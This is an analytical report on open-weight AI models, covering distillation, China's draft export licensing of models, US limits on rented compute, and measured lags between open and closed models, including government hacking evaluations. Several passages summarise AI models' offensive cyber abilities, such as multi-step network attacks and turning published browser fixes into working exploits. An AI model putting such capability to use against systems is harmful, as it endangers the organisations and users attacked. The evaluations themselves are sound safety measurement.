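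Distillation weakens the lead claim because a company can keep its weights private and still give away some of what makes the model good by selling access. It can ban suspicious customers or hide more of the model's reasoning, but it still has to show customers the answers. Distillation doesn't explain why a competitor then publishes its own model. It made a good model cheaper for the accused companies to build, but they could have kept that model closed.

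The fear of distillation also discourages American companies from publishing their models. The Manhattan Institute gives it as one reason why leading laboratories don't open even their older models. It proposes protecting companies from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation, on the condition that they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests.

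### China's draft export controls

Meanwhile, China's government sent mixed signals about open models. On 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included banning public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

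On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence for the other 26. Models would need a licence if they met any one of three conditions:

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
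2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. The model ranks among the world's top ten.

The licence would cover weights, source code, architecture designs and some training methods. ChinaTalk found that in October no published Chinese model met the compute condition, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had passed the condition of two trillion parameters.

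The first two conditions give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, favour mixture-of-experts models. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in training is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. If it used all its parameters on every token, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁶, well over.

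The top-ten condition could be the broadest, because it counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety or training efficiency. A model of moderate ability could therefore qualify by being widely used. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings apply.

The ministry answered questions about the draft on the same day. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the answers in Chinese, and they distinguish between moving a model abroad and letting foreigners use it:

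| What a company does with a controlled model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | No licence needed |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
| Has already published the technology | No licence needed |
| Publishes new weights | Licence needed, with automatic approval |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly with automatic approval |
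| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Licence needed |

The ministry said that exports with automatic approval could go ahead almost as soon as the company had filed the paperwork. But in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* (2026), Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the system will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites Colville's concern that the rules could delay or prevent hosting deals between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Such deals are very important for models as large as K3, which most users can't run themselves.

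Automatic approval would not help with the banned technologies. These include AI that can write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, whose exposure could seriously threaten the state or the economy. If a general-purpose model were good enough at hacking to fall under the ban, its developer could not legally publish the weights.

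Under a part of the announcement that took effect immediately, companies must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. This requirement applies until the ministries adopt the final list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the list, and connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta in December 2025. Chinese officials later had the deal reversed.

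On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) noted that foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before this. The two cases show that the system could approve a release within a week. But a state-media account had good reason to publicise quick approvals, and the two cases are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they disliked.

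### What the controls are for

The ministry said it wanted to keep AI safe and under human control while encouraging open-source development. It gave the example of malicious code that terrorists or criminals might use against government systems. The state-owned newspaper Global Times added an economic reason in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* (2026). It complained that American investment rules had pushed some Chinese companies to move abroad with their technology, and presented the list as a way to protect China's rights and interests.

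The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* (2026) argues that the draft order's real purpose is leverage, since it changes almost nothing for exporters today but lets China slow or stop exports whenever it likes. The article notes that the draft covers chip design and large computing clusters, which carry no risk of misuse, and that its conditions for models would catch nearly any leading Chinese model, dangerous or not. The draft also leaves online access unrestricted, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese company.

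The chip and cluster rules are good evidence that safety isn't the only aim. The exemption for online access is weaker evidence, because it is consistent with both safety and other aims. A company that runs the model itself can cut off criminals, or a whole country if a government orders it to. OpenAI's GPT-3 service was similarly ambiguous, since it let the company both prevent misuse and charge for access.

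ChinaTalk thinks the draft combines protecting intellectual property with protecting the state, and notes that Xi has long treated the first as part of the second. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS says the draft may signal a shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases but isn't doing so now.

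The text of the draft supports Thorbecke best. It requires a licence for open releases but promises to approve them automatically, which suggests that the government wants some control over them but doesn't want to stop them. In the short term the draft might produce more releases, because anything already public is exempt, and ChinaTalk noted that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive.

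The public consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, the American law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which technologies the rules would cover and which activities companies had to register. On 3 December, another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still called the document a consultation draft in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

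Companies had begun to adjust while the export ban was still a proposal. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026) that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

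The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but there are other possible reasons. In October the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly in November that models would soon be capable of real harm in hacking and then in biology. Zhipu had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed when no rule required it, so it may have returned to its old practice.

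Ben Cottier suggested in 2022 that followers might eventually stop publishing because they decided the best models were too dangerous. Tencent and Moonshot still published their models, but made them less dangerous first. Leaving hacking material out of the training data works better for this than only training the model to refuse.

### How much governments influenced the releases

The US government may have unintentionally encouraged Chinese releases. In October 2022 it restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), call these two events "dual shocks" for Chinese developers, who quickly turned to open-weight models as they tried to catch up. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, also links chip limits and state support to China's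 emphasis on open development and rapid use of AI across the economy.

The chip controls can't be the whole explanation. Meta and Mistral published models though they faced no such limits, and several Chinese companies that did face them stayed closed, at least for a time. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better, and the company did not announce that it would open its Ernie model until February 2025, a few weeks after R1. Competition from DeepSeek explains that timing much better than a chip rule from 2022. The controls probably made publication more attractive to companies that were already behind, by limiting how many customers they could serve themselves.

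China's government had supported open-source AI in general terms since its 2017 national plan, and it gave companies money and other help. It also promised in official documents to share AI with poorer countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* (2026) traces this promise from a 2023 AI governance initiative through an August 2025 economic plan to Xi's speech in Shanghai. But a general policy is different from an instruction to publish a particular model, and nothing in Liang's interview suggests that he was following such an instruction.

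Official praise mostly came afterwards. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, and in February 2025 he was among the business leaders who met Xi. Xi's most prominent endorsement of open-source AI came in July 2026, eighteen months after R1, when the government could already see what it had gained. According to an article in Lawfare, open weights are like the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries twenty years earlier, in that a nearly free product brings a country into a larger system that it then finds hard to leave. Weights create less dependence than equipment, however, because a user who has downloaded a model can keep running it on any suitable machine, whatever the supplier does.

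The Chinese government's largest contribution before 2026 may have been to leave the companies alone. Webster (2026) recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had speculated ever since R1 that Beijing would force its companies to close their models, yet the releases continued. Because the Chinese state controls its companies so tightly, it has some responsibility for the releases it allowed, even if the idea came from the companies.

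Both governments had more direct influence by the end of 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain data centres abroad to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimated that such remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on it more than other Chinese developers, some of which train partly on Chinese chips.

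A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that, if the company lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot was trying to rent more machines in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Data centres that already supply companies like Moonshot have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

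## How far released models have trailed the best closed ones

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the leading American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put the lag at about eight months. Any estimate depends on which tests are used and on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

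### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI based its four-month estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

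Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 held the lead until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Going by these scores alone, K2.6 would last have matched the best model on 17 November, 154 days before its own release, which puts it about five months behind.

The public waited longer than Epoch's figure for a released model as good as GPT-5, which came out 256 days, or more than eight months, before K2.6. Epoch's figure is shorter because GPT-5 led for over three months, and Epoch counts from the end of that lead.

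The scores are also uncertain, since a slightly different set of test results would have changed them. Epoch therefore resamples its results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model can count as level even when it is probably a little worse. K2.6's plausible range was 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 150.8 to 161.4, so K2.6 might well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. That would shorten its lag:

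| Best model that K2.6 counts as matching | When a better model appeared | K2.6's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 18 November 2025 | 154 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 11 December 2025 | 131 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 5 February 2026 | 75 days |

Epoch's average for the whole period rises from four months to six if an open-weight model has to score higher outright.

Epoch also measures the gap in points. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap can change while the lag in months barely moves. When K2.6 came out, it was six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and K2.6 was nearly eight points behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found in June that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but was nine points behind Claude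 Fable 5, 51 to 60.

### Is the gap growing?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged three months. The later rise to four months is smaller than the difference caused by the choice of matching rule, so it is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The lag has also varied widely around the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* contrasts the wait of more than a year for an open model at GPT-4's level with the four-month wait for R1.

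In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era. By their count, it was 8.5 months for reasoning models. For models that carry out long tasks such as programming on their own, it was 4.8 months, ending when K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 in their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

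Epoch AI had not updated its overall figure by late November 2026, but *Open-weight models*, its list of its work on the subject, includes two narrower estimates from that autumn. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind at hacking.

### Hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It also had each model attack a simulated company network ten times. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

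GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two results.

V4 Pro fits that range less well. AISI considered it comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but the newsletter Import AI (2026) placed it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so the lag could be as long as eight months. In the network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was released.

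AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but overall it found GLM-5.2 closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. This supports AISI's warning against inferring a model's other abilities from its hacking results. AISI also said it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements it had seen that April in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

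Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, didn't match them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it in July, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

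A model several months behind the best closed ones can still be dangerous. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Zhipu would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. Later that month, Epoch reported that the model had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

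### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. In the first version of Epoch AI's estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) warned only that closed developers may have better unreleased models. Epoch later added that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

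CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this explanation. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and kept two of them away from developers as far as it could:

| Test | Held back from developers | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | No | 97% | 92% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | No | 90% | 91% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | Yes | 44% | 60% |
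| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly | 46% | 63% |

Tuning may not explain all of the difference. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on an existing training site. DeepSeek's model may be weaker at long, multi-step tasks, which public exams rarely include.

To combine its tests, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is

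p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI converts θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

Distillation can make a model look closer to a stronger one than it is, because some abilities transfer better than others. In Epoch AI's figures for small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the smallest scored 84% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science, against R1's 72%. A developer that distilled a stronger model and reported mostly mathematics scores would seem to have nearly caught up. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking, but one can't tell from the test scores how Moonshot trained it.

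Leading labs also have their models before they release them, which adds to their lead. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5. If a lab keeps a model private for 114 days and equivalent open weights arrive four months after its release, the lab has had that level of ability for nearly eight months before anyone can download it. The lab spends part of that time on testing and further training, so it can't use all of it. Open-weight developers also hold models back, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. This delays public access, but it also means these developers are closer to the leader than they appear from release dates.

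### Why it may be smaller

Testers can also underestimate open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from those it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A badly configured copy would lower scores further, though CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. Epoch's index leaves out open and closed models that lack enough public test results. V4 Pro had no score in Epoch's May table, so the index may have been missing the best open-weight model on some days. The omission probably made little difference, because CAISI rated V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which K2.6 had already passed.

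K3 and the American models differ less in the hacking help people can get from them than in hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, but the versions on sale block many of the same requests. An attacker may get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

Price matters too. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task, while V4 Pro cost 28 cents at DeepSeek's advertised prices. A user could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check whether one has worked, as when breaking into a computer.

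### Expected leads and measured ones

The writers who discussed leads before 2023 gave figures for different things:

| Author | What the figure describes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Usual leads in earlier technology races | A few months to a few years |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | A lead that might be enough to dominate | A year or so |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Time for five others to match a dangerous leader | Two years |
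| Karnofsky, 2022 | Time before anyone else deploys similar AI | Six months to two years |
| Cottier, 2022 | How closely at least one willing publisher would follow | Within a year |

Only Cottier's figure is about companies that want to publish, and even CAISI's eight-month estimate is consistent with it. The measured lags are within Bostrom's range but too short to support Kokotajlo's argument, unless the leading lab makes very good use of a few months or keeps its best models private for much longer than it has so far.

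Karnofsky's minimum lead is longer than the average lag Epoch found, but the lag under Epoch's stricter rule just reaches it, and CAISI's estimate exceeds it. However, the company he imagined needed a lead over everyone, including rivals that don't release their weights, and real leaders have had almost no lead over such rivals.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April, although Meta's previous major model had failed. All four companies kept these weights private, and the leader was only weeks ahead of the next closed company.

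### Did published weights keep followers close?

Keeping weights closed therefore didn't give any company a long lead over its rivals, but it did delay public access. If Anthropic had published Opus 4.6's weights in February, anyone could have downloaded a model that good at hacking four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

The length of the lag doesn't show whether published weights helped the followers get so close. It depends both on how far behind some companies are and on whether they choose to publish. On the day Moonshot released K2.6, Alibaba had a closed model, a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, that scored 150.2, slightly less than K2.6. Both companies were about equally far behind the leaders, but only Moonshot published its model.

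Labs can catch up without access to a leader's weights. Epoch's newsletter mentions researchers who change jobs, gossip, and rivals who work out a method from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Followers can also distil a leader's model. About four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch doubts that these methods fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but it thinks distillation could reduce that disadvantage several-fold.

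Closed rivals can also learn from open-weight models, so their closeness to the leaders doesn't prove that published weights were unimportant. A developer can study another company's open-weight model, train on its outputs without fear of a ban, or use it as a starting point. The leaders can do this too, and Epoch points out that they have the computing power to use a good idea at a larger scale.

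If China's proposed licensing rules led companies to stop publishing weights, that could test whether published weights had kept the closed developers close to each other. If the gaps between those developers then stayed the same, published weights probably weren't the reason. If the followers fell behind, the cause would be harder to identify, because the new American limits on rented computing power would be slowing the Chinese companies at the same time.

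## Why the motives for release were missed

Open-weight models can stay close to the best closed ones only while some company is able to build them and willing to publish them. Before 2023, writers on catastrophic risk gave much more thought to which companies could build such models than to why one might publish them. Blaming them for this is fair only if the motives were visible at the time.

### What a reader could have known

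AI companies had been giving away valuable software for years. In August 2016, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the Chinese search company Baidu was releasing PaddlePaddle, its deep-learning framework (ready-made code for building and training models). Google had already released TensorFlow, Microsoft CNTK and Amazon DSSTNE, and Facebook had opened some of its tools.

Free frameworks made other companies dependent on their publishers. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, nearly all small and medium-sized Chinese AI companies relied on American frameworks, because building their own took too much money, time and talent. Google's free phone software, Android, created the same kind of dependence. *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) recounts how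 the Chinese phone maker Huawei put more effort into its own open-source operating system when it lost its licence to Google's version of Android in May 2019.

China's cabinet, the State Council, had made open source part of national AI policy by then. One of the four basic principles in its July 2017 AI development plan is "Open-Source and Open". Under that heading, the council called for companies, universities and researchers to share their innovations, for the civilian and military sectors to share theirs, and for China to take an active part in AI research worldwide. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for open-source hardware and software platforms. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the plan available in English within two weeks.

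The plan is not a forecast of DeepSeek, however. Its passages on open source concern tools and platforms rather than trained models, and another of the four principles gives companies the main role in choosing technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology followed up the plan by appointing companies to build "open innovation platforms" for uses such as speech recognition and computer vision. Companies launched ten new platforms in late August 2019 alone, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET.

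Some analysts in the West understood what the Chinese government wanted. In slides from May 2021, MERICS (2021), a German institute that studies China, called open source a "strategic industrial policy tool" for Beijing, which hoped to keep its access to foreign technology while building a Chinese alternative. Rebecca Arcesati and Caroline Meinhardt, who worked there, also explained that publishing their technology made companies better known, helped them attract and keep staff, and gave outside developers a reason to use their platforms.

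The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a more theoretical argument in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (December 2022). He treated AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which becomes valuable only as many other industries adapt to it. An AI company lacks the industry-specific data and knowledge to make all those adaptations itself, so it gains when outsiders can learn and modify its tools. In an industry such as aircraft manufacturing, by contrast, sharing would mostly leak secrets to competitors. Ding concluded that a government trying to promote AI has reasons to favour openness that it doesn't have in most of the industries it supports.

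Openness also gave Chinese companies some protection from American sanctions. In August 2020 Docker, an American company whose software many firms use to run programs in the cloud, barred companies on a US government blacklist from some of its services. Ding noted that the ban did not affect the open-source version of Docker's software, which most developers used.

In June 2025, five months after DeepSeek published R1, the Polish research institute OSW (2025) explained why Beijing had chosen open-source AI. It listed lower costs and risks, faster adoption, foreign talent, expansion abroad and less reliance on foreign code. Most of the reasons that companies and analysts have given for open models since 2023 appeared earlier in work on software:

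| Reason for openness | Who described it for software before 2023 | Who gave it for open AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the company better known | Arcesati and Meinhardt | Justin Wong of Moonshot |
| Helps with hiring | Arcesati and Meinhardt | Zuckerberg and Liang |
| Gets developers to build on the company's technology | Arcesati and Meinhardt | Zuckerberg |
| Speeds up adoption across the economy | Ding | OSW |
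| Reduces dependence on foreign technology | Arcesati and Meinhardt | OSW |

Readers still could not have predicted from these precedents what companies would do with weights. A framework helps people build models but contains no trained model, so a company can publish its framework and keep its best products private. Google published TensorFlow but kept PaLM private. Openness also didn't always help followers catch up. PaddlePaddle had 1.9 million users by 2021, but Arcesati and Meinhardt found that it trailed TensorFlow by a factor of eight on the code-sharing site GitHub.

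Ding had given openness less prominence a few years earlier. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) analysed Chinese AI through four drivers: hardware, data, algorithms and the commercial environment. Ding wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Allan Dafoe also worked, and thanked Dafoe for comments. The risk writers therefore had a China specialist as a colleague, but he didn't yet treat open source as a main part of China's strategy.

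By the end of 2022, a reader could have known why companies and governments might want openness, and could have seen Meta and Zhipu release copies of GPT-3. Cottier went further and predicted, with about 56% confidence, that well-funded companies would publish models close to the frontier. Few of the other authors have explained why they didn't make that prediction, so most explanations rely on inference from their texts.

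### An algorithm that could leak

Scott Alexander, who criticised OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, is an exception. Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, recalled that he and several others had objected because they didn't yet know about computing power, training or scaling. He wrote that "we assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak". If so, anyone who obtained the AI could have run their own frontier laboratory. He finds today's situation less frightening because people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it.

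The mistaken belief that the whole secret of AI is an algorithm could also have kept people from seeing the commercial motive for release, though Alexander doesn't say that it did. A company that published such an algorithm would give away everything it had, so only a very generous or very careless company would do it. But a company that publishes weights gives up only one product.

Alexander's memory only partly matches his 2015 essay. The essay's villain, Dr. Amoral, ran other people's designs on a supercomputer, so Alexander knew that hardware mattered for running an AI, but he seems not to have expected training to be the expensive part. Others paid more attention to computing power at the time. Bostrom thought it might become the main difference between developers, and in a 2017 talk Dafoe named hardware as a big driver of AI progress, alongside algorithms, talent and data.

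The belief that algorithms would leak may explain what people wrote in 2015, but it also can't explain what they wrote after GPT-3. By 2022, people in the field knew that a leading model was a very expensive set of weights. Yet Karnofsky, writing that year, still discussed at length how the leading company's model might be stolen and gave little thought to a competitor that would publish one.

### The good of the world and the good of the firm

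Much of this literature was about what people should do. Bostrom asked whether openness was desirable for the world and set aside its tactical advantages for particular groups. Dafoe (2018) said in *AI Governance* that he focused on risks rather than opportunities partly because markets are often less likely to deal with risks. Many later writers on AI policy started from this research agenda. Its division of work is sensible, but it directs researchers away from what companies will do for profit without encouragement.

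These statements are the writers' own descriptions of their scope. They don't show that the choice of scope caused the writers to miss anything. Bostrom wrote that studying the short-term effects of openness can help explain the behaviour of people who don't care about the long term, but he didn't go on to ask how such people would affect the race he was worried about.

Giving good advice is also hard without predicting what others will do. Shevlane and Dafoe knew this when they deliberately left rival publishers out of their analysis.

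Other authors did consider what each competitor stood to gain. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, every team acts in its own interest, but there is only one prize, so the model leaves out a team that expects to lose and wants customers, recruits or cheaper computing in the meantime. These authors probably missed the motives for release because they viewed self-interest too narrowly, not because they ignored it.

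### Attention to the leader

Dafoe opened his research agenda with a scenario in which a leading AI laboratory realises that, with a big push, it could probably develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory, governments and others would need to know. Karnofsky's Magma and the project in *Superintelligence* that has a decisive lead were in similar positions.

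Focusing on the leading lab makes the benefits of releasing weights hard to see, because the leader usually has the most revenue to lose and is right to keep its weights closed. That focus was reasonable if the first very powerful system would decide the outcome, since the second company's business plan would then hardly matter.

Several authors did write about followers, which is evidence against this explanation. Cottier and Yudkowsky both made forecasts about them. Dafoe asked in his 2017 talk what countries like France and Saudi Arabia would do if they had no Google or Amazon of their own. He thought the world might be entering an era of "AI nationalism", in which such countries would try to build national champions.

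France got such a company in Mistral, which published weights to win customers. Dafoe foresaw that countries would want these companies but didn't raise the possibility that one might give its models away to make up for starting late. Except for Cottier, these authors treated followers as competitors trying to overtake the leader or as careless people who might cause an accident. Their attention to leaders therefore explains much of why they missed the motives for release, if it includes their habit of imagining followers as smaller versions of the leader.

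### Openness as a cause

Many people first encountered openness in AI as a moral cause. OpenAI, EleutherAI and BigScience all described their openness as a public service. Bostrom's example of an unusually open laboratory was an altruistic one, and even Cottier expected followers to publish mainly out of generosity or because others persuaded them.

The debate was still partly ideological in 2024. After several days of discussion that July, the signatories of a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper wrote that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to treat the release of weights as a fight between rigid camps for and against openness. Their wording suggests that people had often done so, but it describes the debate a year after Llama 2 came out and doesn't show what any particular author thought before 2023.

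Bostrom knew there could be selfish reasons for openness, since he called recruitment a reason "quite independent of any altruistic concern" with scientific progress. People who dismissed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a publicity stunt also suspected self-interest, but as a motive for secrecy rather than release.

Writers who saw openness as ideological, and so expected idealists to publish, would have been partly right about DeepSeek, given Liang's account of his motives. They would have been wrong, though, if they also assumed that idealists had little money.

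### Secrecy imposed by governments

Anyone who expected governments to take over the leading company, as Shulman did in 2008, would also have had less reason to study companies' motives. Dafoe's research agenda has a section called "Control, Closing, and Securitization", and none of its headings mentions open source or release. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, one of Dafoe's research questions was how the US government could influence AI companies.

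However, Dafoe's research question was not a forecast, and his other remarks support the opposite conclusion. In 2017 he told an audience that many military and government reports treated superintelligence as too distant to need attention yet. He expected governments to become more involved "at some point". These views gave him good reason to ask what companies would do before governments acted.

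Public evidence, including the 2017 plan, also suggested that the Chinese government might encourage openness. In March 2021, the phrase "open source" appeared in China's national Five-Year Plan for the first time, in a passage encouraging companies to publish software code and hardware designs. Late that year, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a target of two or three open-source communities with global influence by 2025. Ding had warned in 2018 against seeing Chinese AI policy as monolithic, since ministries, local governments and private companies were pursuing their own interests.

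The expectation of government control now looks reasonable but premature. The US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and China proposed licences for publishing powerful weights four months later. In February 2023, Ding warned in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development* that the openness that best promotes AI might conflict with the government's wish for control and security. A writer in 2018 who expected Beijing to restrict releases eventually would have been right about the direction, but Chinese companies published weights for years before the licence proposal.

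None of the five explanations covers every author. The focus on leaders fits the most texts, since it applies equally to Bostrom in 2014 and Karnofsky in 2022. The belief that algorithms would leak has the strongest testimony but applies to the shortest period. The explanations could also have reinforced each other. An author who pictures AI as a single decisive algorithm has little reason to study the company in second place, and will probably expect governments to seize the algorithm once they understand it.

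### In defence of the earlier writers

The leading developers did keep their best weights private, as OpenAI's Charter and Sutskever's email had suggested they would. Writers who expected only that were right, and it would be unfair to fault them for a prediction about followers that they never made. This defence doesn't apply to authors whose arguments also required followers to keep their weights private.

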